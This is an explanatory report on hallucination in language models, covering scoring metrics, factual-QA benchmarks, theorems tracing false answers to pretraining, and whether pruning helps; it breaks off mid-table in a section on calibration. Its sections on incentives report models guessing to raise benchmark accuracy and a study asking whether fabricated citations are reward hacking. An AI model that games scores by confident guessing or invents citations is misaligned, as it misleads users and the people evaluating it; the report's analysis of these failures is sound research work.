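# Hallucination in language models, and whether pruning reduces it

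## What counts as a hallucination in factual question answering

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. When a user asks a model for a fact it does not have, it often gives a plausible but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) open *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* with a test from 11 November 2025, in which they asked three chatbots, without web search, what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT said the letters could mean several things and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not spell PGGB, and described it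 as a closed-end fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it did not know or asked for context. A diagram in the paper includes one real meaning of the initials, the Production Guild of Great Britain.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research for lay readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". For question answering, it helps to define a hallucination more narrowly as a plausible but false factual statement that a model gives as an answer instead of abstaining (declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know"). This definition makes clear that a model can avoid a false answer either by learning the fact or by abstaining.

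### Weights, training and pruning

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) by combining the text so far with its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Developers set the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights step by step to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false. As OpenAI points out, the model is trained only on examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good replies to questions, to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

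Pretraining stores many facts in a model's weights, along with grammar and spelling. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights (also called parameters) alone, without documents or search. A closed-book question is one the model must answer from this knowledge. The knowledge is incomplete, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false answers even when the training text contains no errors.

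"Pruning" has three meanings in this field. Weight pruning deletes some of a trained model's weights, or sets them to zero, to make the model smaller or faster. The share of weights removed is called the model's sparsity. Targeted removal switches off particular neurons, attention heads (the components that relate one word of a text to another) or weight components that researchers have linked to some behaviour, such as giving false answers. Training-data pruning leaves out part of the training text before the model is trained. Any of these may also remove facts. A model that has lost a fact may abstain where it used to answer correctly, or it may make up an answer, and the case for pruning as a remedy for hallucination depends largely on how often each happens.

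### Unfaithful, copied and outdated answers

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and asks where the games took place according to the document. If a model replies "Paris", its answer is true but doesn't match the document, and *HalluLens* counts it as a hallucination. Under a definition based on truth, the reply is instead a failure of faithfulness, which is agreement with a text supplied to the model, whether or not that text is true.

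Models that keep closely to supplied documents are not always good at answering closed-book questions, which they must answer from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on both. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth on the closed-book questions and fourteenth on the documents, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked ninth on the questions and second on the documents. A remedy that makes summaries more faithful may therefore not improve a model's recall of facts, and evidence about one ability is weak evidence about the other.

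Two other kinds of false answer look invented but have a different origin. A model may repeat an error from its training data, or give an answer that was correct when that data ended but is now out of date. Bang and colleagues imagine a model with data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo in 2021 when a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 this answer was false, because Paris had since held the games. They do not call it a hallucination, because they define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the user's input, and they treat a statement as consistent if any part of the training data supports it. They do count a model's description of "Storyhouse", a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong that the model praises for its collection of novels. They call a conflict with the training data extrinsic hallucination and a conflict with the input intrinsic hallucination,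 and they criticise two widely cited surveys, by Huang and others and by Zhang and others, for confusing hallucination with factual error.

There is a good argument for their stricter usage. A model can avoid inventing a bookstore by abstaining, but correcting a stale fact requires new information, so the two faults need different fixes. Deciding whether an answer is true also requires a judge outside the model, and judges sometimes disagree. The stricter usage is hard to apply, though, because few people outside a laboratory can inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and by asking about things that do not exist. Another objection is that a false date misinforms the user whatever caused the error.

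The definition based on truth is more practical for counting false answers, and most published counts use it. However, a grader who compares an answer with a reference cannot tell whether the model invented a false answer or copied an error from its training data. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation and treat falsehoods in the training data as one cause of hallucination among others. Outdated facts are easier to exclude, because benchmark designers can choose questions whose answers do not change.

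*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the narrower term "confabulation" for an answer that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that varies arbitrarily when the question is repeated. In an example from OpenAI that fits this definition, a chatbot gave three different wrong titles for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different wrong dates for his birthday. A copied error would tend to be the same each time.

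### Correct, wrong or abstained

When a model is asked a closed-book question with a single right answer, it can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. Nearly every figure in this field is a ratio calculated from the counts of these outcomes, and the choice of ratio can change which of two models ranks higher.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use three of them. They also allow a fourth grade, for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *i* for incorrect ones, *p* for partially correct ones and *a* for abstentions. Then:

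- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a false answer, so it is closer to a measure of how readily the model guesses. A model with low accuracy can still have a low hallucination rate. When Jackson and colleagues published their results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% and 81%.

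The net score takes off one point for each wrong answer, but the penalty can be set differently. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average, which is more than zero only when *q* is above the confidence threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% when *L* = 1, 75% when *L* = 3, and 90% when *L* = 9. No single value suits every use; Kalai and colleagues remark that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator.

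Accuracy is the case where *L* = 0, which makes the threshold zero too. Any guess that could be right then has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a guess at a stranger's birthday with one chance in 365. On the SimpleQA benchmark, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini gave 20.6% correct answers, 76.8% wrong ones and 2.6% abstentions, while GPT-5-mini gave 16.0%, 20.8% and 63.2%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave wrong answers more than three times as often. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones gives net scores of about −56 for o4-mini and −5 for GPT-5-mini, so both would have scored higher by never answering.

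Readers also have to check how an author defines "hallucination rate". OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, as do Kalai and colleagues in one of their figures. For GPT-5-mini, this gives 21%. Jackson and colleagues' formula gives 25% for the same answers. Dividing wrong answers by attempted questions, also a reasonable measure, gives 57%. From here on, this report uses Jackson and colleagues' definition unless it names another.

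Another common measure is the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) concede in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that it can reward guessing. With *N* questions, *A* attempts and *c* correct answers, the F-score equals 2*c*/(*N* + *A*), and one more attempt raises it, on average, whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains, on average, from any guess with a better than 20% chance of being right. The threshold can never rise above 50%, however harmful errors may be. Wei and colleagues say that a score with a fixed penalty for wrong answers avoids this problem.

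### Four benchmarks

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A human annotator wrote each question and linked to the evidence, a second annotator answered it without seeing the first answer, and the team kept it only if the two agreed. The answer had to be beyond dispute, unlikely to change, and available by the end of 2023. The annotator who wrote the question also looked at four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. To check the finished set, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions. After reviewing the disagreements by hand, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

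A language model grades each reply using the reference answer. For a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. Hedging does not change the grade of a false answer, so a reply that names both men is incorrect even if it includes a caveat about not being totally sure. "I don't know" and advice to look the match up both count as not attempted.

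SimpleQA had bigger problems than its estimated 3% error rate. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a Google revision of the benchmark, reports that 119 of the original questions ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. The team first allowed each source document only once, which left 3,095 questions, and then removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664. They dropped 809 more because the publishers of the source pages restrict AI developers' use of their sites. Balancing topics and answer types left 1,218, and removing questions with conflicting sources left 1,073. They also gave numerical answers explicit ranges, so a longitude for Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022 now counts as correct. Finally, they discarded questions that all the leading models could answer, which left 1,000. The revised benchmark uses the same grades as SimpleQA, with an improved prompt for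 the grading model, and its headline figure is the F-score. The cleaning made the test easier for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 55.1 on the original set to 58.4 just before the final cut, but removing the questions that all the leading models could answer lowered it to 55.6.

FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of the suite by Cheng and colleagues, has 2,104 questions that reflect the interests of many users (one reads "kevin abstract hometown"), though the team favoured the rarer topics among them. Wikipedia has to support every answer, so the fact was very probably in a model's training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the answers using search, and the team kept only the questions that five open-weight models all failed without search. Three human annotators checked each remaining question. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades each response three times as correct, incorrect, not attempted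 or unknown (when the grade is unclear). Using a Google model to propose answers and grade responses is a little awkward, because Google models took the top two places. However, Cheng and colleagues found the same ranking when they compared its grading with that of a panel including models from OpenAI and xAI. Their main measure is accuracy, and they report the share of abstentions separately as the hedging rate.

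AA-Omniscience, from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues had a software agent write the questions from authoritative sources and revise or remove ambiguous ones. For example, the agent replaced "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" with a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Models get no tools and are told to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A Gemini model grades the answers. If the reference answer for the heat content of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Abstaining on every question would have earned a net score of 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models of the first edition, but every model attempted at least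 42% of the questions.

The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the first edition, but the drop does not indicate that the models got worse. The formula for the hallucination rate is unchanged, and the "Omniscience Index" is now called the net score.

All four benchmarks over-represent questions that models fail, so a hallucination rate of 60% on any of them doesn't estimate how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use. Such figures are safest to use for comparing models, or two versions of one model, on the same questions with the same instructions. Instructions can change the results even when a model's weights stay the same. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, its abstentions on SimpleQA fell from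 63.2% to 1.5% and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

### When the rate falls and false answers multiply

The hallucination rate has a weakness that matters a great deal for pruning. Suppose we test two hypothetical models on 1,000 questions, and neither gives any partially correct answers.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
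| Model A | 600 | 320 | 80 | 60% | 80% | 28 |
| Model B | 400 | 420 | 180 | 40% | 70% | −2 |

Suppose that Model B is Model A after some treatment. Its hallucination rate is ten points lower, but it gives 100 more false answers and 200 fewer correct ones. The rate fell because its denominator, the number of questions the model fails to answer correctly, grew from 400 to 600. Model A answered 80% of its 400 falsely. The treatment made the model forget 200 more facts, and it gives false answers to only half of the questions about these, which lowers the average to 70%. In general, forgetting lowers the rate whenever a model gives false answers less often about facts it has lost than about facts it never had.

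The distortion also works in the other direction. If Model A learned the right answers to the 80 questions on which it abstains, and nothing else changed, its hallucination rate would rise from 80% to 100%.

These ratios also feed into model rankings. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If the components add up, Model B would gain half a point for its lower hallucination rate but lose two points for accuracy, so its overall score would fall. A paper that reported only the hallucination rate would misleadingly make Model B look better.

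Counting wrong answers directly avoids this problem but creates another, since a model that never answers has no wrong answers. A remedy should therefore be compared with the simplest way of getting the same reduction, which is to leave the model unchanged and withhold its lowest-confidence answers. We call a change to a model a valid mitigation if it lowers the number of wrong answers and loses no more correct answers than abstaining in this way would for the same reduction.

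Model B fails the first condition. The second is easier to overlook. Suppose that Model A, without being pruned, withholds its 200 least confident answers, of which 150 were wrong and 50 correct. It now gives 550 correct answers and 170 wrong ones. Suppose also that a pruned version, Model C, gives 170 wrong answers but only 500 correct ones. Model C has a better net score than the original Model A (33 against 28) and a lower hallucination rate (34% against 80%). Its rate is even lower than the 38% that Model A reaches by abstaining. But Model C is a worse choice than the abstaining Model A, because it gives as many wrong answers and 50 fewer correct ones.

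This bar depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If Model A withheld answers at random, removing 150 wrong answers would also remove about 280 correct ones, and Model C would look excellent by comparison. Real models can do much better than random. In GPT-5-mini's two runs on SimpleQA, abstaining reduced wrong answers by 55.9 percentage points and correct answers by 5.8 points, so it lost roughly one correct answer for every ten wrong ones it avoided. Most of the answers withheld on SimpleQA would have been wrong anyway, so on easier questions abstaining would lose more correct answers for each wrong one avoided. A pruning study that reports only one percentage before and after doesn't allow this comparison, which requires counts of correct, wrong and withheld answers for both versions of the model, on the same questions and under the same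 instructions.

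## Why language models state false facts

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to two stages of a model's development. Pretraining produces a model that makes up facts it has not learned. They argue that later training reduces the problem but does not end it, because developers compare models using scores that reward guessing. OpenAI released their preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They support the claim about pretraining with theorems, but the claim about scoring is an argument about incentives, supported by weaker evidence.

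### From writing text to judging it

Proving that a program trained to imitate text will sometimes write falsehoods is harder than it may seem, because some language models never do. A model that answers every prompt with "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set, but both imitate human language poorly. A perfect imitation of error-free text would also make no errors, but it would need an impractical amount of training data. The proof has to cover the models that developers actually build, which fit a large but finite body of text fairly well.

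Kalai and colleagues compare the task of writing text with the task of judging it. In their setup, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) sees many statements labeled "valid" or "error" and then has to label new ones. Half the statements are valid ones from the kind of text the language model trains on, and half are plausible errors picked at random. In one of the preprint's examples, "Greetings. How can I help?" is valid and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error. A classifier can learn to tell these apart because spelling follows patterns. In another, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is an error, but no pattern in the names or dates distinguishes them.

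Any language model can serve as a classifier of this sort, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues set a cut-off and count a statement as "valid" if the model's probability for it is higher. Their cut-off is 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. Theorem 1 then links the model's mistakes as a classifier to its mistakes as a writer:

*g* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

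- *g* is the generation error rate, the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- *m* is the misclassification rate, the share of the half-and-half collection that the model labels wrongly.
- |*V*| is the number of plausible valid statements, and |*E*| the number of plausible errors.
- δ (delta) compares two totals for the statements above the cut-off: the probability the model gives them and the probability they have in the training distribution (the source from which the training text is a sample). It is the difference between these totals.

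The proof treats wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected valid statements separately. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the collection. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the error adds at least twice as much to *g* as to *m*. The valid statements that the classifier rejects have a total probability in the training distribution equal to twice their share of the collection. The model gives the same total probability, to within δ, to all statements at or below the 1/|*E*| cut-off. Very little of this can go to valid statements, because there are only |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must go to errors.

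Suppose, for example, that a model has to state someone's birthday, which is missing from its training sample, although the wider body of text always gives it correctly. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The model spreads its probability evenly over the dates, so each gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. Used as a classifier, it therefore rejects every response. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the collection, so *m* is 0.5. Nothing lies above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

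Theorem 1 assumes that the training distribution contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect it to produce even more false statements, which makes the result stronger. The bound is only useful if there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a true-or-false question, |*V*|/|*E*| is at least 1, and the bound falls to zero or below. The version of the theorem for questions and answers also assumes that the training data consist of dialogues with the same mix of questions that users ask. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic, but again expect higher error rates when the assumption doesn't hold.

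The result depends most on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small, because pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the text that actually occurs. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling them all down by the same factor would reduce the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has a δ near zero, as long as it is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

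Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration, and compare it to checking that a weather forecaster's average prediction of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. A forecaster can pass this check and still be wrong about most individual days. The OpenAI preprint reprints a chart of GPT-4's results on multiple-choice questions as evidence that real models pass stricter checks. The probabilities the pretrained version gave its answers matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good responses.

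### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 gives a number only once someone works out a classifier's lowest possible error rate, which is very high for some facts. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program can learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photograph.

Kalai and colleagues study an idealised case in which every question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others. A model can memorise the answers in its training data, but the data contain no information about the rest. Since training cannot depend on the missing answers, the proof in their supplement treats them as if they were drawn at random after training. Any classifier that is already fixed by then will, on average, be wrong about them half the time. Theorem 1 doubles the classifier's error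 rate, which gives an error rate roughly equal to the probability that a question concerns a fact missing from the training data.

Nobody can count missing facts directly, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate how often they will come up. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new is the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. This works because an observation picked at random from the sample can stand in for the next one, and it is new compared with the rest only if it occurred once. If a training set mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, the chance that the next mention concerns a new person is about 20%. From this, Kalai and colleagues derive the rule that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained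 model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

Facts that appear once in the training data matter to the bound only because they indicate how much the data leave out. Models do not necessarily get those facts wrong. The supplement describes a learner that memorises every fact in its training data, including those that appear once, and guesses at random about the others. This learner is calibrated and has an error rate close to the bound, but it makes errors only on facts it never saw. Real models can do worse because they also have limited room to store facts.

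The 20% is also a share of mentions, not people. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 mentions are of one celebrity's birthday, and the other 100 are of 100 different people. Then 99% of the people appear only once, but the once-seen share is 10%. The theorem weights questions the same way, as if nine out of ten were about the celebrity. A model's error rate can therefore be far above the bound on a benchmark that favours obscure people.

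The full statement, Theorem 3, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

*g* ≥ *s* − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the number of questions answered exactly once in those examples, divided by *N*, and *k* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). The term with *N* allows for an unlucky sample and is small only when *N* is very large. If *s* is 20% and δ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate for birthdays of at least about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with a million. With 10,000 examples, it guarantees nothing. The simple 20% rule is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

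Kalai and Vempala had already linked the Good-Turing estimate to hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), but their model had no prompts and did not allow a response such as "I don't know". The theorem in the 2025 preprint includes both. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because a model can learn how often to abstain on each question without learning to abstain when it lacks the answer. The learner in their supplement abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does on each question, but people write "I don't know" when they themselves lack a fact, which has little to do with which facts the model lacks.

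A model that loses a fact through pruning is much like one that was never trained on it, and pretraining teaches neither to abstain from answering. This is a reason to doubt that pruning reduces hallucination.

The bound allows models to make almost no errors on spelling and capital cities, for different reasons. Spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, so *m* is close to zero and Theorem 1 forces almost no errors. The name of a country's capital is about as arbitrary as a birthday, but the training data repeat it many times, so *s* is close to zero. These low values remove the reason to expect false answers but don't guarantee correct ones, although Kalai and colleagues say that models rarely get capitals wrong. They also report that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely supports the predicted relationship between hallucination, calibration and the share of once-seen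 facts.

References to books and articles fit this explanation less well. Authors list their publications on personal websites and CVs, and other people cite them, so the share that appears only once should be low. Yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that their result is a lower bound, so the actual error rate can be higher, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is plausible, but it means that the once-seen share can badly underestimate how often a model will make something up.

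The preprint "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes some errors to a poor model, and better training data may not fix these. An extreme case is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", so across the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time. A more recent example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

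### Why guessing scores better

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it more helpful and truthful. Kalai and colleagues accept that this reduces false answers. To explain why many remain, they start with how benchmarks treat a model that declines to answer.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model has learned the answers to 400. On each of the other 600, its best guess has a 10% chance of being right. If it abstains on those, it gets 400 right and none wrong, for an accuracy of 40%. If it guesses, it can expect to get 460 right and 540 wrong. Guessing raises its accuracy to 46% and moves it up the rankings, although it now answers more than half of the questions falsely. If the test also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, abstaining would score 400 and guessing would score −80 on average.

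Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response when a model is scored only on accuracy, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. This is true however small the chance is, as with a guess at a stranger's birthday. It also holds for a model that can search the web, whenever its search fails to settle the question.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini had a lower accuracy than the older o4-mini despite giving far fewer wrong answers. OpenAI had reported the same pattern in an earlier run, in which GPT-5-mini (in its "thinking" version) got 22% of questions right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, compared with 24%, 75% and 1% for o4-mini. The older model had the higher accuracy because it guessed more often. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini's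 accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's was 20.2%.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine of them grade responses as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the difficult question set Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software fix passes a set of tests. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. A response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, while a fair response with some issues, which may include hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer.

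Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and scoring has changed a little since then. Artificial Analysis now gives some weight to the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models. Even in 2025, there were exceptions outside the main leaderboards. One is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one of its questions, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of an explosion, and the model is asked which of them planted the bomb. The correct answer is that there is no way to know.

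Adding more tests of this kind may not be enough. The OpenAI preprint contrasts hallucination with the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of a reply. Developers can correct that overuse with a single test because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other benchmarks, whereas abstaining lowers scores on nearly all of them. When Kalai and colleagues made four leading models check their answers for consistency and abstain if the answers disagreed, all four made fewer errors but also answered fewer questions correctly.

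This evidence shows that the incentive exists, but not that it is why models hallucinate, and OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Several of the ten benchmarks test coding, mathematics or instruction following, and the survey gives no evidence that guessing on those tests makes a model more likely to invent a birthday. Developers also choose what to reward during training, regardless of what leaderboards measure. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below its predecessor on SimpleQA accuracy, so the pressure from accuracy scores cannot be overwhelming.

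In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in the pretrained models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the further-trained models but not in the pretrained ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for citations also had a larger effect than asking for a longer answer, by 12.6 points in the analysis planned in advance and 28.4 in a corrected one.

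These results are consistent with the idea that later training rewards answers that merely look well supported. But Naboulsi also predicted that training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. To separate a lack of knowledge from an incentive to fabricate, the study compared questions whose real sources are obscure with questions that have no real source. A model that simply cannot recall a citation should behave similarly on both, while a model rewarded for fabricating should behave differently. The absence of the predicted effect weakens the case for incentives. A simpler explanation for the other results is that a model trained to follow instructions supplies citations when a user asks for them. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", since a proof would require changing the reward during training and observing the result.

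It is hard to tell whether the low figure for pretrained models counts against the claim that hallucination begins in pretraining, because a model that gives few citations has few chances to invent one.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In the OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that Theorem 1 does not mean every language model must hallucinate. They describe a simple system, built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, that never hallucinates. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

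The theorem doesn't force such a system to make errors, because its δ is large. In the birthday example, a model that always answers "I don't know" puts all its probability on a response that the training distribution never gives to that question, so δ equals 1 and the guaranteed error rate falls below zero. In general, a model that makes no errors on facts it couldn't learn has to depart from the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that models should be "poorly calibrated" after further training, by which they mean only that δ should be large. Such a model can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense that its confidence matches how often it is right.

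The database example shows that a system can avoid false answers by answering very few questions. It doesn't show that developers can train a general-purpose chatbot to avoid them while still answering a wide range of questions, and other theoretical work finds a trade-off between avoiding errors and breadth.

Some researchers argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) offer several proofs in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. The first uses a method called diagonalization. They list all possible language models and all possible questions in order, then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

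The argument is valid, but it counts any response that differs from the defined answer as a hallucination. If a model says "I don't know", the procedure defines the correct answer as something else, so the abstention counts as an error. The proof therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly. Kalai and colleagues agree, and OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. The proof doesn't settle whether a model can avoid hallucinating when the definition of hallucination excludes abstentions. It also uses artificial "correct" answers, chosen to make the models on the list fail, so it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about real people or places.

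Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must fail on infinitely many questions. Their printed proof contains a mistake. It is meant to return to every model infinitely many times, but its formula, *k* mod (*k* + 1), always equals *k*, so it reaches each model only once. This is easy to fix by going through the models in the order 0; 0, 1; 0, 1, 2; and so on. The repaired proof still counts abstentions as errors.

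Another of their proofs uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If a model made only a finite number of mistakes on the task, someone could correct them with a table and obtain the algorithm Turing proved impossible. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong infinitely often. But the proof assumes that the model cannot abstain. Mohsin and colleagues note that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness", but a model that admits it cannot tell whether a program will stop has not misinformed anyone.

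*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes a different objection to OpenAI's account. It argues that hallucination is built into the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, because a transformer produces coherent continuations of text but has no means of its own to ensure that they are true. On this view, better incentives can at best limit how often hallucinations appear in a model's answers, and eliminating them requires a component outside the transformer, which the paper calls a "Licensing Oracle".

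Part of this criticism is mistaken. Kalai and colleagues use their theorems to trace the origin of hallucination to pretraining, so they do not attribute it to incentives alone. Their bound also applies to any model that fits the distribution of its training text closely enough, whether or not it is a transformer, so a new type of network would not escape it merely by being different.

The more serious disagreement is about whether training and scoring can get a transformer to abstain at the right times. Abstention clearly responds to incentives, since GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when only correct answers earned credit. But even under ordinary instructions it gave more wrong answers than correct ones, so *Incentives or Ontology?* may be right that incentives will not eliminate the problem. Even if incentives only limit what a model says, they would still give users most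 of what they need, because users are not misinformed by guesses they never see.

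## Calibration: answering only when confident enough

A system can withhold a model's doubtful answers if it can estimate how likely each one is to be right. The model drafts an answer, the system gives the draft a confidence score, and the user sees the answer only if the score is above a fixed threshold. Otherwise the user sees "I don't know". Researchers call this selective prediction. How well it chooses which answers to withhold depends on the threshold and the quality of the score. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't correct a false answer or supply a missing fact.

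### The threshold rule

The confidence threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) follows from the average score of an answer. If a right answer scores 1 point and an error loses *L* points, an answer with probability *q* of being right scores *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* = *q*(1 + *L*) − *L* on average. Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only when *q* is above *t*.

The thresholds for *L* = 1, 3 and 9 are 50%, 75% and 90%. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, a system should therefore give it at the two lower penalties and withhold it at the highest. Answering earns an average of 0.6 points at *L* = 1 and 0.2 at *L* = 3, but loses an average of 1 point at *L* = 9. A penalty of 100 points, which *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) stated in some of its prompts to leading models, requires 99% confidence.

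An examiner can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns them into 1, 0 and −*L*. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

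The table below applies different confidence thresholds to a hypothetical model that answers 1,000 questions. The model gets 95% right in one group of 300 questions, 80% in a group of 200, 60% in another group of 200 and 20% in the last 300. Its confidence score for each question equals its accuracy in that question's group.

| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 | Score at *L* = 9 |
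|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 625 | 375 | 0 | 250 | −500 | −2,750 |
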